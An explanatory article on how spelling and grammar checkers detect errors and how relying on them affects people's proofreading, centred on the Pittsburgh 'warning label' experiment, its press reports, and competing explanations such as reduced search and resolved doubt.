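# Spelling and Grammar Checkers: How Reliance on Them Affects Proofreading

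## How checkers find errors and how people proofread

A spelling checker compares the words of a text with a stored list and marks those that may be misspelled. A grammar checker examines sentences and marks problems such as a verb that disagrees with its subject. Both leave the writer to decide whether to change the text, but autocorrect replaces what the writer typed without asking.

Ralph Gorin, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote the first spelling checker for general English text in 1971. By the mid-1980s the makers of popular word processors had built checkers into their products, and Microsoft added a grammar checker to Word in 1992. A few years later Word began to check text while the writer typed. Browsers and email programs now do the same, so writers who want to proofread unaided have to turn the checker off.

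Because checkers are usually right, their effect on proofreading is hard to guess. A writer who relies on one catches slips that would otherwise have stayed in the final text, but may also search less carefully for errors the checker does not mark. How much that matters depends on which errors checkers tend to miss and how well people find errors without one.

### Dictionary lookup

The oldest and simplest method is to look up each word of the text in a list of accepted spellings. "Graffe" is not on the list, so the checker marks it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this kind of misspelling a non-word error in the textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*.

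The lookup takes no account of what the writer meant, so it flags correct words that aren't on the list, such as surnames and new products, and misses wrong words that are. A longer list reduces the number of correct words flagged. Jurafsky and Martin cite a finding by Ahmad and Kondrak (2005) that a 100,000-word dictionary held only 73% of the different words in a collection of web queries; "google" and "multiplayer" were among the missing. But a longer list can also miss more errors, because it includes rare words that are identical to common misspellings. In *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007), the computer scientist Peter Norvig describes a small demonstration program that left "wonted" and "planed" unchanged where the writers had meant "wanted" and "planned", because both are real words.

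Researchers once disagreed about how large a spelling checker's dictionary should be. Peterson suggested in 1986 that dictionaries might have to stay small, because larger ones let more typing errors pass as real words. Three years later, Damerau and Mays found that larger dictionaries did better in practice, and designers have mostly used large ones since. One Google system used the ten million most frequent word forms in a large sample of web pages. Such a list inevitably includes many misspellings, so the system also had to weigh how common each form was.

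### From a misspelling to a suggestion

Once the checker has marked a word, it can look for the word the writer probably intended. It usually starts with edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string into another. Each change adds, drops or replaces one letter, or swaps two neighboring letters. Most spelling errors involve just one such change, so many programs begin with the words at distance one.

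Jurafsky and Martin work through the misspelling "acress". By Norvig's formula, a string of *n* letters has 54*n* + 25 strings one edit away, counting a few duplicates. For the six-letter "acress", that makes 349. Only six of them are English words: actress, cress, caress, access, across and acres.

The program ranks the six candidates by multiplying the probability of each word appearing in ordinary text by the probability that a typist would turn it into "acress". Designers estimate the second probability by counting slips in large collections of errors, such as how often people drop a "t" after a "c". If *x* is what the writer typed and *w* is a candidate, the score is P(*w*) × P(*x* given *w*). Engineers call this the noisy channel model because it treats the typed word as a correct word distorted by noise, which here means the writer's errors.

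| Candidate | The slip it would imply | Frequency of the word | Probability of the slip | Score (× 10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" typed for "o" | .000299 | .0000093 | 2.8 |
| actress | "t" left out | .0000231 | .000117 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s" | .0000318 | .0000321 | 1.0 |
| access | "r" typed for "c" | .0000916 | .000000209 | 0.019 |
| caress | "c" and "a" swapped | .00000170 | .00000164 | 0.0028 |
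| cress | extra "a" | .000000544 | .00000144 | 0.00078 |

"Across" ranks narrowly ahead of "actress" as a correction for "acress" because it is a far more common word, although dropping the "t" of "actress" is the likelier slip. The correct word is "actress", since the sentence was about a performer and contained the phrase "versatile acress whose". When Jurafsky and Martin take the neighboring words into account, "actress" ranks first by a wide margin, because "whose" follows "actress" about once in a thousand times and follows "across" about six times in a million.

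Norvig's program, which ignored context, corrected 68% of the 400 misspellings in its final test. He thought a program would need to use the surrounding words to reach 90%.

### Real-word errors

Dictionary lookup misses real-word errors, which are wrong words that are themselves correctly spelled, such as "across" typed for "actress". Some are typing slips, such as "there" for "three", and others come from confusing words that sound alike, such as "role" for "roll". Jurafsky and Martin, citing a 1992 survey by Kukich, put real-word errors at between 25% and 40% of all spelling errors.

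To catch misspellings that are themselves real words, a checker has to treat every word as a possible error. For each word, it collects similar-looking alternatives and estimates how well each one fits the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin's example is the phrase "two of thew", where "thew" is an obscure word for muscular strength. The calculation assumes that people type the word they intend 95% of the time, which strongly favors leaving "thew" alone. But "the" is millions of times more likely than "thew" to follow "two of". Multiplying the two probabilities gives "the" a score of 333 and "thew" a score of 9.45, so the program proposes "the".

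The result depends on how often the writer is assumed to make errors. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if errors are rare enough, the same reasoning might favor keeping "thew". Designers can also train a program on particular pairs that people confuse, such as "affect" and "effect". This can be very accurate for the pairs on the list, but it doesn't help with other pairs.

### Grammar rules and language models

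Traditional grammar checkers work from rules. The program looks up each word's part of speech, parses the sentence to identify the subject, verb and other parts, and then tests the result against rules of agreement, tense and word order. In "The list of items are ready", the program should link "list" to "are" and apply the agreement rule, but it will miss the error if it takes "items" for the subject. English is difficult to parse because so many words can be more than one part of speech; "free" can be an adjective, an adverb, a noun or a verb.

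A language model is a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is, based on patterns in a very large body of text. It can rate "is" as more probable in that sentence without a rule about agreement. Newer models can also write a corrected version of a sentence, which a checker compares with the original to show the differences. Such a system can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for. It can also suggest changes to a correct sentence, and the writer has no rule to look up that would explain them.

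### Four outcomes and one threshold

Whatever method a checker uses, each word has four possible outcomes. The checker may mark an error, leave an error unmarked (a missed error), mark a correct word (a false alarm), or leave a correct word unmarked.

Two percentages describe how well a checker works: sensitivity, the share of real errors it marks, and specificity, the share of correct words it leaves alone. A checker could reach perfect sensitivity by marking every word, and perfect specificity by marking none, so neither figure means much alone.

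Between those extremes lies the alerting threshold, which is how suspicious a word must look before the checker marks it. Jurafsky and Martin describe one form of it. A basic noisy channel program tends to overcorrect, replacing names and other rare words with common ones. More careful systems therefore suggest a change only when the alternative beats the typed word by a set margin. (Whether to go further and replace the word automatically is often a separate decision.)

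In "two of thew", the odds favored the alternative by about 35 to 1. With a required margin of 10 to 1, the checker marks the word, which is a false alarm if the writer was discussing muscular strength. With a margin of 50 to 1, it leaves the word unmarked and misses an error if the writer meant "the". No threshold can be right for both writers, because they typed the same letters.

The figures below are invented to show how the trade-off works in a text of 1,000 words, 20 of which are errors.

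| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | 12 | 17 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 3 |
| Correct words marked (false alarms) | 5 | 40 |
| Correct words left alone | 975 | 940 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 85% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 95.9% |

Lowering the threshold catches five more errors but adds 35 false alarms. Specificity drops by less than four percentage points, but because correct words outnumber errors by 49 to 1, a small percentage of them is a lot of words. At the high threshold, 12 of the 17 marks point to a real error, compared with 17 of 57 at the low one, where the writer has to dismiss more than two marks for each useful one. Moving the threshold only trades missed errors for false alarms, while better use of context can reduce both, as it did for "acress".

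### Proofreading unaided

People miss errors too, but for different reasons. According to research reviewed in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019), a silent reader's eyes rest on a point for about a quarter of a second, then jump about eight letters, and proficient readers can skip up to a third of the words in a passage. Readers fill in much of what they skip from their knowledge of the language and the subject. If a writer leaves the last word off a well-known saying, most readers supply it without effort. Psychologists call this top-down processing. It helps comprehension but hinders proofreading, because readers can see what they expect instead of what is on the page.

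Burgoyne measured how many errors proofreaders miss. In the second of two experiments, 100 undergraduates each typed an essay of roughly 500 words on student life. An experimenter corrected each essay, and a program then inserted 20 errors. Ten were non-words ("nofes" for "notes") and ten were real words that made no sense in context ("like" for "life"). Each student proofread one essay on a screen, either their own or another student's, with instructions not to go back over it. They found 88.2% of the non-word errors and 83.2% of the real-word errors, or about 17 of the 20 overall. They found 91.1% of the errors in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 82.0% of those in function words, such as "or" and "are". The function words were also shorter, and readers skip short words more often, so length may explain some of that gap.

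These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday proofreading. Burgoyne had told the students that the essays contained errors, and about one word in 25 was wrong. Vigilance, meaning sustained attention in searching a text for errors, should be easier to keep up for three minutes in a text like that than through a long report with a typo every few pages. Even so, the students missed about one error in seven. Those whose eyes stopped at more places found somewhat more errors, with a correlation of .22. Real-word errors, which dictionary lookup cannot catch, were also harder for people to find.

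Knowing a text well can help people proofread it, despite the common belief that they are worst at proofreading familiar text, especially their own. Burgoyne describes an experiment by Levy (1983) in which some participants read error-free versions of short passages several times before proofreading versions with errors. They worked faster and found about 10% more errors than participants who had not read the passages before. In 1986, Levy and colleagues found that familiarity also helped with real-word errors. A reader who already understands a passage may have more attention left for the words themselves, and can compare the text with what it should say.

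Evidence that people are worse at proofreading their own writing comes from Daneman and Stainton (1993), who had students proofread essays they had just written. These students caught 20% fewer errors than students who proofread a stranger's essay after reading it three times. The difference disappeared when the writers waited two weeks, and Daneman and Stainton attributed it to overfamiliarity. Their first experiment had only ten people in each group. In Burgoyne's first experiment, a near replication with 63 students, writers found 88.6% of the errors in their own fresh essays, while students reading someone else's found 83.3%, a difference that could be chance. His second experiment gave some support to the original idea. Students who had spent five minutes memorizing their own essay found 82.8% of the errors, while those who had memorized another person's found 88.8%, a difference just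 short of statistical significance. Across both experiments, the average disadvantage for one's own writing was 0.11 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included both a real disadvantage and a real advantage. Predicting words from meaning can hide errors, but it is not established that familiarity usually makes this worse.

### Not knowing and not noticing

A misspelling can survive proofreading because the reader does not know the right spelling, or because the reader knows it but does not notice the mistake. In her dissertation *Spelling*, Aguilera Rodriguez (2011) calls this failure to notice "error blindness" and links it to attention. Producing the correct spelling is a separate task, which she links to working memory and to how well the writer has stored the word in memory. In her three experiments, people detected and corrected errors in a word's sound pattern more easily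 than errors in its meaningful parts, such as endings. Working on paper or on screen did not by itself affect their accuracy.

Most proofreading experiments test whether people notice errors rather than whether they know the correct form. Burgoyne, for instance, altered short, frequent words and avoided pairs like "their" and "there", because a student who confuses the two may not regard the wrong one as an error. The same distinction affects what a writer needs from a checker. Someone who typed "teh" needs only the mark, while someone who cannot spell "accommodate" also needs the suggestion. Turning off the checker to read more attentively will not help the second writer, who never learned the spelling.

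### Automation complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a usually reliable tool, or the task it covers, less than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of experiments that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias means making errors because of a tool's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, looked for it by comparing error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, separates omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice without checking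 it or despite contrary evidence. A writer who overlooks "role" for "roll" because the checker left it unmarked makes an omission error, and one who accepts a wrong suggestion makes a commission error. People also miss errors without a tool, so only a comparison with unaided work can show that the tool was the cause. In one such comparison, described in Skitka's report, 80 students watched gauges and a map while tracking a target. The aid gave no prompt for six events, of which students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7.

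## The Pittsburgh experiment on skilled writers

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, led an experiment that compared aided and unaided work in proofreading. Students corrected a business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and others with it off. Galletta, Durcikova, Everard and Jones published the results in 2005 as *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*

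In the 2005 results, students with high verbal test scores left about twice as many of the errors the checker did not mark when it was on as when it was off. With it on, they did no better on those errors than students with low scores. The checker helped both groups with the errors it did mark. Newspapers presented the research more broadly, as evidence that checkers reduce good writers to the level of weak ones.

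### What the researchers expected

The researchers started out worried about weaker writers, because it takes some skill to notice the errors a checker misses and to reject its bad advice. Checkers of the time made many mistakes. In an analysis by Kies that the paper cites, Word found only six of the 20 most common grammar errors, and its suggestions for two of those six were wrong.

Bad advice can also lead to more bad advice. The researchers gave Word the sentence "Multiple regression was run", which refers to a single statistical analysis. Word underlined "regression" and suggested "regressions". If the writer accepted this, Word then underlined "was" and suggested "were". The resulting sentence was grammatical but no longer meant what the writer intended.

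Galletta and his colleagues expected high scorers to edit better than low scorers, and both groups to edit better with the checker than without it. But they thought low scorers would miss out on part of the benefit, because they would not know when to overrule the software. Their detailed predictions depended on how the checker treated each item:

- **Errors the checker marks:** both groups would improve, low scorers more, since high scorers would find most of these errors anyway.
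- **False alarms:** only low scorers would do worse, because the wrong advice would fool them.
- **Missed errors:** both groups would do worse, low scorers more, because they would put more faith in unmarked text.

### The letter and the students

After a pilot study with 20 people, the researchers recruited 33 undergraduates and 32 graduate students. With the students' permission, they measured verbal ability by admission test scores from university records: the SAT for undergraduates and the GMAT, a business school test, for graduates. They split each group at its median, which was 570 for the undergraduates (range 460 to 720) and 34 for the graduates (range 21 to 44). This gave 33 high scorers and 32 low scorers. Of the 65 students, 28 worked with the checker off and 37 with it on.

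The letter contained 15 test items. Five were errors that Word marked, five were errors that it missed, and five were correct passages that it marked as wrong. One of the missed errors was the "role" in "Go ahead with the complete role-out". After each student finished, the researchers counted how many items of each kind were wrong. A perfect score was zero, which required correcting all ten errors and leaving the five correct passages alone.

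Undergraduates and graduates performed about equally well, so the main comparisons are between high and low scorers, with and without the checker.

### Results for each kind of item

The predictions held for errors that Word marked. Without the checker, low scorers left many more of these errors uncorrected than high scorers did. With the checker on, both groups left fewer, and low scorers improved so much that the two groups became indistinguishable.

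With the checker off, high and low scorers did about equally well on the passages that triggered false alarms. With it on, both groups followed the wrong advice, changed correct text, and did far worse. Verbal ability made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to protect the high scorers. In *Automation Bias*, a doctoral thesis on errors caused by automated aids, Gadala (2017) notes that low scorers were misled by slightly more of the false alarms.

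The most surprising result involved the errors that the checker missed. Unaided high scorers found many more of these than unaided low scorers and had the best results of any group. High scorers who used the checker left about twice as many uncorrected as unaided high scorers did, which put them level with the low scorers. The checker's effect differed significantly between high and low scorers, but contrary to the prediction, it hurt the high scorers more.

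The paper is less clear about whether weaker writers also did worse with the checker on. Its results section describes the high scorers sinking to the low scorers' level, which suggests that the low scorers stayed roughly where they were, and Gadala reads the results that way. But the conclusion states that both groups got worse at finding errors the checker missed. The paper's statistics do not settle the matter, because a large loss among high scorers could produce the significant average effect even if low scorers did not change. The safest reading is that, with the checker on, high scorers clearly found fewer of these errors, while low scorers found slightly fewer or just as many.

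### The newspaper figures of 2003

Many people first heard of the research two years before the paper came out. An Associated Press report, *Study* (2003), described 33 undergraduates who had proofread a one-page business letter, about half of them with Word's checker. It gave the average number of errors for each group:

| Verbal SAT score | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
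| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

These figures are more dramatic than any in the text of the 2005 paper. High scorers made more than three times as many errors with the checker as without it, and their lead over low scorers shrank from 7.3 errors to one. Low scorers also did worse with the checker, making 38% more errors.

The 33 students are probably the 33 undergraduates who made up half of the 2005 sample. The 2005 paper reports each kind of error separately, but the press figures combine them in one total, so they don't show how many of the high scorers' 11 extra errors the students overlooked and how many they introduced by changing correct passages.

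The totals also do not fit the scoring system of the 2005 paper. That system had only 15 items, so no student could score worse than 15, yet the newspapers reported averages of 16 and 17. Even the unaided low scorers, at 12.3, had more errors than the ten real ones the paper describes. The earlier count must have included something else, perhaps other errors in the letter or new ones that students introduced. The figures therefore cannot be converted into shares of the 15 items or compared directly with the 2005 results.

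Writers who cite the study on errors that checkers miss should therefore use the 2005 result, that high scorers left about twice as many of these errors with the checker on. If they quote the rise from 5 to 16, they should describe it as an early figure, from 33 undergraduates, for all errors in one letter. Neither figure shows that checkers double or triple the errors in ordinary documents.

The CBS News story *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* reported that among students who used the software, the number of errors was "far greater" for those with higher scores. This is easy to misread, because the story's own figures show that high scorers with the checker made slightly fewer errors than low scorers, 16 against 17. The increase in errors with the checker was far greater for high scorers.

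News stories give details of the letter. In the sentence "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls", Word treated the name "Bales" as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have", but didn't flag "rolls", which should have been "roles". A student who trusted the checker would have added one error and left the other in place. CBS News also mentions "Web sight" and "please fined attached" among the letter's errors. The Daily Northwestern, a student newspaper, reports another false alarm, in which Word suggested changing the correct plural "managers" to "manager's".

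### What one letter can show

The letter contained five items of each kind, which makes the kinds easy to compare. It also means that the checker was right about only five of the 15 items, and that half of its marks on the test items were false alarms. The researchers chose these equal numbers, and there is no reason to expect them in an ordinary document. Whether a checker reduces the total number of errors depends heavily on the proportions of the three kinds.

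The figures below are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. In both documents, a writer working without the checker fails to correct 30% of the real errors. With the checker on, the same writer fails to correct 10% of the errors it marks and 60% of the errors it misses, and introduces errors into 40% of the correct passages it marks.

| | Items in a test letter | Wrong, checker off | Wrong, checker on | Items in another document | Wrong, checker off | Wrong, checker on |
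|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Missed errors | 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 15 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 25 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

The writer behaves the same way in both cases, but the checker adds 2.5 errors to the test letter and removes 2.3 from the other document. Similarly, in the flight simulation that Skitka described, students with the aid missed more of the events it didn't flag but did better overall. The Pittsburgh results are useful for understanding what happens when a checker is wrong, but they don't help much in deciding whether people should use one.

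Including the false alarms in a pooled total also biases it against the checker, because on those five passages the checker could do little except harm. The text was correct, and with the checker off, nothing prompted anyone to change it. High and low scorers would be expected to do equally well under those conditions, so the fact that they did is little evidence about their skill. The comparison does show that wrong marks lead people to make wrong changes.

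What counts as spoiling a passage also matters. "Bales have proven himself" is wrong, while "Multiple regressions were run" is good English with a different meaning. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, faced a similar difficulty and scored their experiment in two ways. Changing "preventive" to "preventative" was an error under one rule, because the original was correct, but not under the other, because the new word was also correct. Some of their results were statistically significant under only one rule.

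With only five items per kind, one unusually easy or difficult item could shift the result noticeably. Since nobody could leave more than five missed errors, a doubling means that unaided high scorers left at most 2.5 on average, and that the checker added at most another 2.5. All the students worked on the same letter, so the experiment did not measure how the size of the effect varies from one text to another.

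The sample was also small. Dividing 65 students by verbal score and checker setting leaves about 16 in each of the four groups, or about eight if there were 33 students, as press reports said. Paul Fishbeck, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told CBS News that the results were telling despite the small sample. A large effect can show up in a small sample, but its size is then uncertain, so "about twice" is only a rough estimate. The researchers found no unexpected differences in background between the groups, but they do not explain how they decided which students would have the checker, so chance or some unnoticed difference may have contributed to the results.

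Calling the high scorers "skilled writers" is also generous. They were students who scored above the group's median on a verbal admission test. Nobody had assessed their writing, and the experiment included no professional editors. Splitting the group at the median also meant counting students just above it the same as those at the top.

Other measures of skill might identify different people as skilled. Gadala and colleagues had 47 participants, mostly students, correct four passages with a simulated checker and spell 30 words from dictation. The two scores agreed fairly well but not perfectly, with a correlation of .77. Participants who did well in the dictation corrected more misspellings than the others, but they made almost as many wrong changes to correct words, with an average of 7.3 over the four passages compared with 7.6 for the others. Verbal ability similarly gave little protection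 against false alarms in the Pittsburgh experiment.

### The search for a replication

No other researchers appear to have directly replicated the experiment by comparing high and low scorers, with a checker on and off, on the same three kinds of item. In 2017 Gadala described the experiment as the only published study of automation bias to use a spelling checker. *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a 2022 doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, still calls the use of spelling and grammar checkers "a surprisingly little studied subject".

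The closest study to a replication is a master's thesis by Gray (2012) at City University in London, which Gadala summarizes. Gray's participants read first without a checker, then with one that made no mistakes, and finally with one that missed some errors and raised some false alarms. With the accurate checker, everyone did at least as well as before. The imperfect checker helped low scorers, but half of the high scorers did worse with it. This partly fits the Pittsburgh finding that a checker can harm skilled people's performance more. Everyone went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

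Gadala and colleagues used the effect size from the Pittsburgh study to work out how many participants they needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. But they were comparing two alerting thresholds, so every participant had a checker throughout, and their experiment cannot show whether skilled writers would have found more of the missed errors without one.

*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* (2017) reports a related experiment that had an unaided condition but tested a somewhat different question. In it, 64 college students, divided into good and poor spellers by a spelling test, corrected a story and wrote one of their own, with or without a spelling checker. The checker reduced their spelling errors but not their errors with homophones, words that sound alike, such as "which" and "witch". Poor spellers were more likely than good spellers to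 report putting less effort into spelling when they had the checker. If those reports are accurate, the people who relax most may not be the skilled ones, contrary to what the Pittsburgh researchers supposed. However, neither experiment observed effort directly.

The evidence for a loss among skilled writers therefore comes mainly from one small experiment, with some support from an unpublished thesis. The finding is worth taking seriously, but this evidence can't establish how large the loss usually is.

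### Laziness and the warning label

Galletta and his colleagues thought the high scorers had overlooked so much because they relied too heavily on the software. The students behaved "as if they are lazy", the researchers wrote, and stopped looking for errors that the checker had missed. The researchers suggested that people like to avoid effort, and so readily believe that a text is clean when the checker marks nothing.

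The experiment did not measure any of this. The researchers counted the errors that remained in the letter but did not report how long students spent on it, where they looked or how far they trusted Word. They supported their explanation with studies of other technology. In one, users of a television recommender thought it worked well when it suggested programs they had already seen and failed when it suggested unfamiliar ones. In another, error rates as high as 30% did not destroy people's belief in a car navigation system. These studies make overtrust plausible, but they cannot show that it happened in Pittsburgh.

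The undergraduates also had a reason to try, because the researchers had promised them credit based on how well they did, according to CBS News, although everyone received the same credit in the end. Galletta gave The Daily Northwestern a broader explanation than laziness, saying that people are in a hurry, are overconfident and make mistakes, and that the software is imperfect. A lazy student, a hurried student, and a careful student who took the lack of a mark as a sign that a doubtful word was right could all leave the same errors in the letter. The experiment is therefore evidence of automation bias, but it does not establish automation complacency as the cause.

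The researchers had planned the study as a warning to weaker writers, but concluded from the results that everyone needed one. Because they thought the problem lay in people's behavior and not in the technology, they suggested that warning labels on office software might help, though they doubted such labels would ever appear. They did not test whether a label would make anyone proofread more carefully.

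Otherwise, they thought, writers might have to learn from long experience. Obvious mistakes by a checker are helpful because they remind users that the software is fallible. Missed errors don't, because they look like the rest of the text, and the writer may never find out about them unless another reader points them out.

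## Why writers miss errors the checker leaves unmarked

With the checker on, skilled writers in the Pittsburgh experiment corrected fewer of the errors it missed. The researchers attributed this to reduced search, meaning that, out of laziness, the writers never properly examined the incorrect words. A group at City University in London has proposed another cause, resolved doubt. The writer examines the word and isn't sure it is right, but assumes it is because the checker hasn't marked it.

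Gadala and colleagues argue that when skilled writers are unsure about a difficult word, they accept it if the checker leaves it unmarked, even if it is wrong. Weaker writers would have missed these errors anyway, so the checker does not make them miss more.

Nobody appears to have collected the data on text editing needed to settle this. The closest evidence comes from specialists who read mammograms with computer help, and both things may happen there.

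### Why a writer might search less

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe several reasons people search less, most of which do not involve laziness. False alarms take time, so a writer who has to judge ten underlined passages has less time and attention for the rest of the page. People also learn from experience that unmarked material is usually free of errors, so they spend less effort on it. This is reasonable when the tool is reliable, but it means they overlook some of the errors the tool misses.

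Simply having a checker may be enough to make writers miss errors it leaves unmarked. People tend to work less hard in a group because they share the responsibility, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen when people work with a computer, even one they do not trust.

A small loss of attention could greatly affect whether writers catch the errors that checkers miss. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* summarizes early experiments in which background noise made people worse at finding errors that depended on the surrounding words, but not at finding simple misspellings. A distracted writer might therefore spot "teh" but miss "role" written for "roll".

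People also overlook many errors that they could fix. In a 2004 experiment by Figueredo and colleagues, which Gadala describes, participants read student essays first without marks and then with every error marked. In the unmarked copy, average spellers had missed a third of the errors they later corrected. Some of the corrections may have been guesses, since marking a word with only one doubtful spot reveals much of the answer. Even so, people often fail to notice errors they could fix, and a checker could make this worse.

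Parasuraman and Manzey say complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. Editing a letter is a single task, which is one argument against the idea that writers search less for errors when they use a checker. But Gadala cites a 2016 review by Lyell that found automation bias in single tasks too, especially in health care. The review shows that people in those studies made errors without a second task, but not that they searched less, because automation bias covers more than complacency.

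### Gadala's decision model

Gadala worked out how resolved doubt could produce the Pittsburgh result. Her example is a text that confuses "stationary" (not moving) with "stationery" (writing paper), such as "the car was stationery". The model assumes that the writer notices the word, and that the checker only marks words and does not suggest corrections. What happens next depends on what the writer knows:

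| The writer | Checker off | Checker on, error unmarked | Checker on, error marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the word | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| Is unsure | Corrects it or leaves it | Leaves it | Corrects it |
| Does not know it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Changes it, perhaps wrongly |

Suppose a writer types "stationery" instead of "stationary" and the checker doesn't mark it. A writer who knows the difference corrects the word anyway, and probably trusts the checker a little less afterwards. A writer who doesn't know the difference would only change the word if the checker marked it, so missing the error leaves this writer no worse off than having no checker. The missed error only harms a writer who is unsure, because this writer would sometimes have corrected the word without a checker but now takes the missing mark as a sign that it is right.

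In the model, if the checker misses errors in words that skilled writers are unsure of and weaker writers don't know, only the skilled writers get worse. This is the Pittsburgh pattern, and the model explains it without assuming any loss of vigilance. If the missed errors are instead in words that skilled writers know and weaker writers are unsure of, only the weaker writers should get worse. The explanation therefore depends on which words the checker missed.

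That condition is hard to meet, and the known examples from the Pittsburgh letter do not fit it especially well. A good student might hesitate between "role-out" and "roll-out", but it is harder to believe that many students with high verbal scores were unsure about "rolls" in "proven himself in similar rolls". This is a judgment about likelihood, because the researchers did not report testing whether the students knew these words.

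Gadala also considered writers who would not have noticed the word unaided. A mark helps them by drawing attention to the error, and a missing mark makes no difference. Both versions of the model fix in advance whether the writer would notice the word unaided, so a missing mark cannot make noticing it less likely. The model therefore shows that resolved doubt alone could have caused the Pittsburgh result, but not that writers' search for errors stayed the same. It also assumes that the checker cannot sway a writer who knows a word, and that false alarms do not distract anyone.

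### The same scores from different causes

In this invented example, a checker fails to mark ten wrong words in a text. Skilled writers know four of the words and are unsure of the other six. Working unaided, they fix half of those six and leave three errors. With the checker on, they take the lack of marks as a sign that the words are right, and leave all six. Weaker writers know the same number of words but don't know the other six, so they leave six errors with or without the checker.

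Suppose instead that the skilled writers know all ten words, and that the checker affects only their attention. They notice and fix 70% of the errors without the checker, leaving three, but only 40% with it on, leaving six.

| Skilled writers | Words known | Words in doubt | Left unaided | Left with checker on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved doubt | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Reduced search | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

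The explanations produce identical scores, so counting the remaining errors cannot show which is right. A mixture of them would produce the same scores too. For example, skilled writers might know four of the words and be unsure of the rest. If they noticed every error when working unaided and fixed half of the doubtful words, they would leave three errors. If they noticed only two-thirds of the errors with the checker on, and fixed a third of the doubtful words they noticed, they would leave six.

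Reduced search can also explain why skilled writers lose more, without assuming that they are lazier. Suppose the weaker writers' attention also falls from 70% to 40%, but they know only four of the ten words. They fix 2.8 errors unaided and 1.6 with the checker on, so they leave 1.2 more, while the skilled writers leave three more. The weaker writers lose less because they couldn't have fixed the other six errors even if they had looked. But the skilled writers in this example still do better with the checker on, leaving 6 errors against 8.4. In Pittsburgh, the two groups ended up level. For reduced search alone to produce that result, the skilled writers' attention would have to fall further.

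### When a missing mark is good evidence

Writers are often right to let the checker settle a doubt. A writer who can't remember whether "accommodate" has one "m" or two can type it and see whether a mark appears. Dictionary lookup catches nearly any spelling that isn't a word, so an unmarked spelling is almost certainly correct. The same test is unreliable for "stationery", because "stationary" is also in the dictionary.

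How far a missing mark should reassure someone depends on how often the checker marks errors of that kind. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds that the word is wrong, given no mark = odds beforehand × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Suppose a writer thinks a word is as likely to be wrong as right, and the checker leaves 99.5% of correct words unmarked. If the checker marks 99% of non-word errors, the chance that an unmarked word is wrong falls from 50% to about 1%. If it marks only 20% of real-word errors, the chance falls only to about 45%. (Both sensitivities are again invented.) In the second case, the writer has learned almost nothing and would do better to look the word up. Because a missed error is unmarked whichever kind it is, a writer can easily become as confident about real-word errors as about non-word errors.

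In Gadala's model, the same reassurance can also keep an unsure writer from changing a correct word. Suppose the skilled writer with six doubtful errors is also unsure of ten correct words. Working unaided, the writer changes half of each group, which leaves three errors and introduces five, for a total of eight. With the checker on, the writer leaves every unmarked word alone and ends with six errors. The Pittsburgh scores could not reflect this benefit, because none of the 15 test items was a correct word that the checker left unmarked.

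### What would tell them apart

The most direct test would use words the writer surely knows. After the editing task, researchers could ask each participant to choose between the two spellings of every word the checker had missed, and to rate their confidence in each choice. If resolved doubt explains the extra errors, they should be in words participants were unsure of, whereas if reduced search explains them, they should be in words participants knew well. The confidence rating is necessary because someone guessing between two spellings will be right half the time.

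Total reading time for a letter is less informative, because correct marks shorten it and false alarms lengthen it. Time spent on unmarked passages would be a better measure, though writers might also read those passages faster because the checker settles their doubts at once.

Eye movements could help explain why writers miss unmarked errors, because people look at a text differently when they check its spelling. *One page of text* compared several ways of reading and found that participants took longer and made shorter eye movements when checking spelling than when reading normally. The length and rarity of a word also had a larger effect on how long they looked at it, which suggests that they were inspecting words as well as reading them. If a checker makes writers search less, their eye movements over unmarked text should shift back toward those of ordinary reading. If it resolves their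 doubts about words instead, their eye movements should remain much like those of people checking spelling, and they should look closely at some errors but leave them in place.

A pause at an uncorrected error would be fairly strong evidence that the writer had sensed a problem. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* cites an eye-tracking study of transposition errors, in which parts of a sentence are swapped. The errors disturbed people's eye movements only in sentences they later judged ungrammatical. The lack of a pause would be harder to interpret because, as Gadala points out, people can look straight at a target and fail to see it. A normal glance at "rolls" therefore does not prove that the writer considered the word and accepted it.

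No published study appears to have made these measurements on people editing text with a checker on and off. Gadala proposed eye tracking as future work, along with asking participants afterwards whether they had left a particular error because they had not seen it, had been unsure, had not known the correct spelling, or had trusted the tool, which did not mark it. She warned that seeing the word a second time would probably influence their answers. The closest to direct evidence is still the college students' reports of their own effort in the 2017 experiment, in which mainly the poor spellers said they tried less with a checker.

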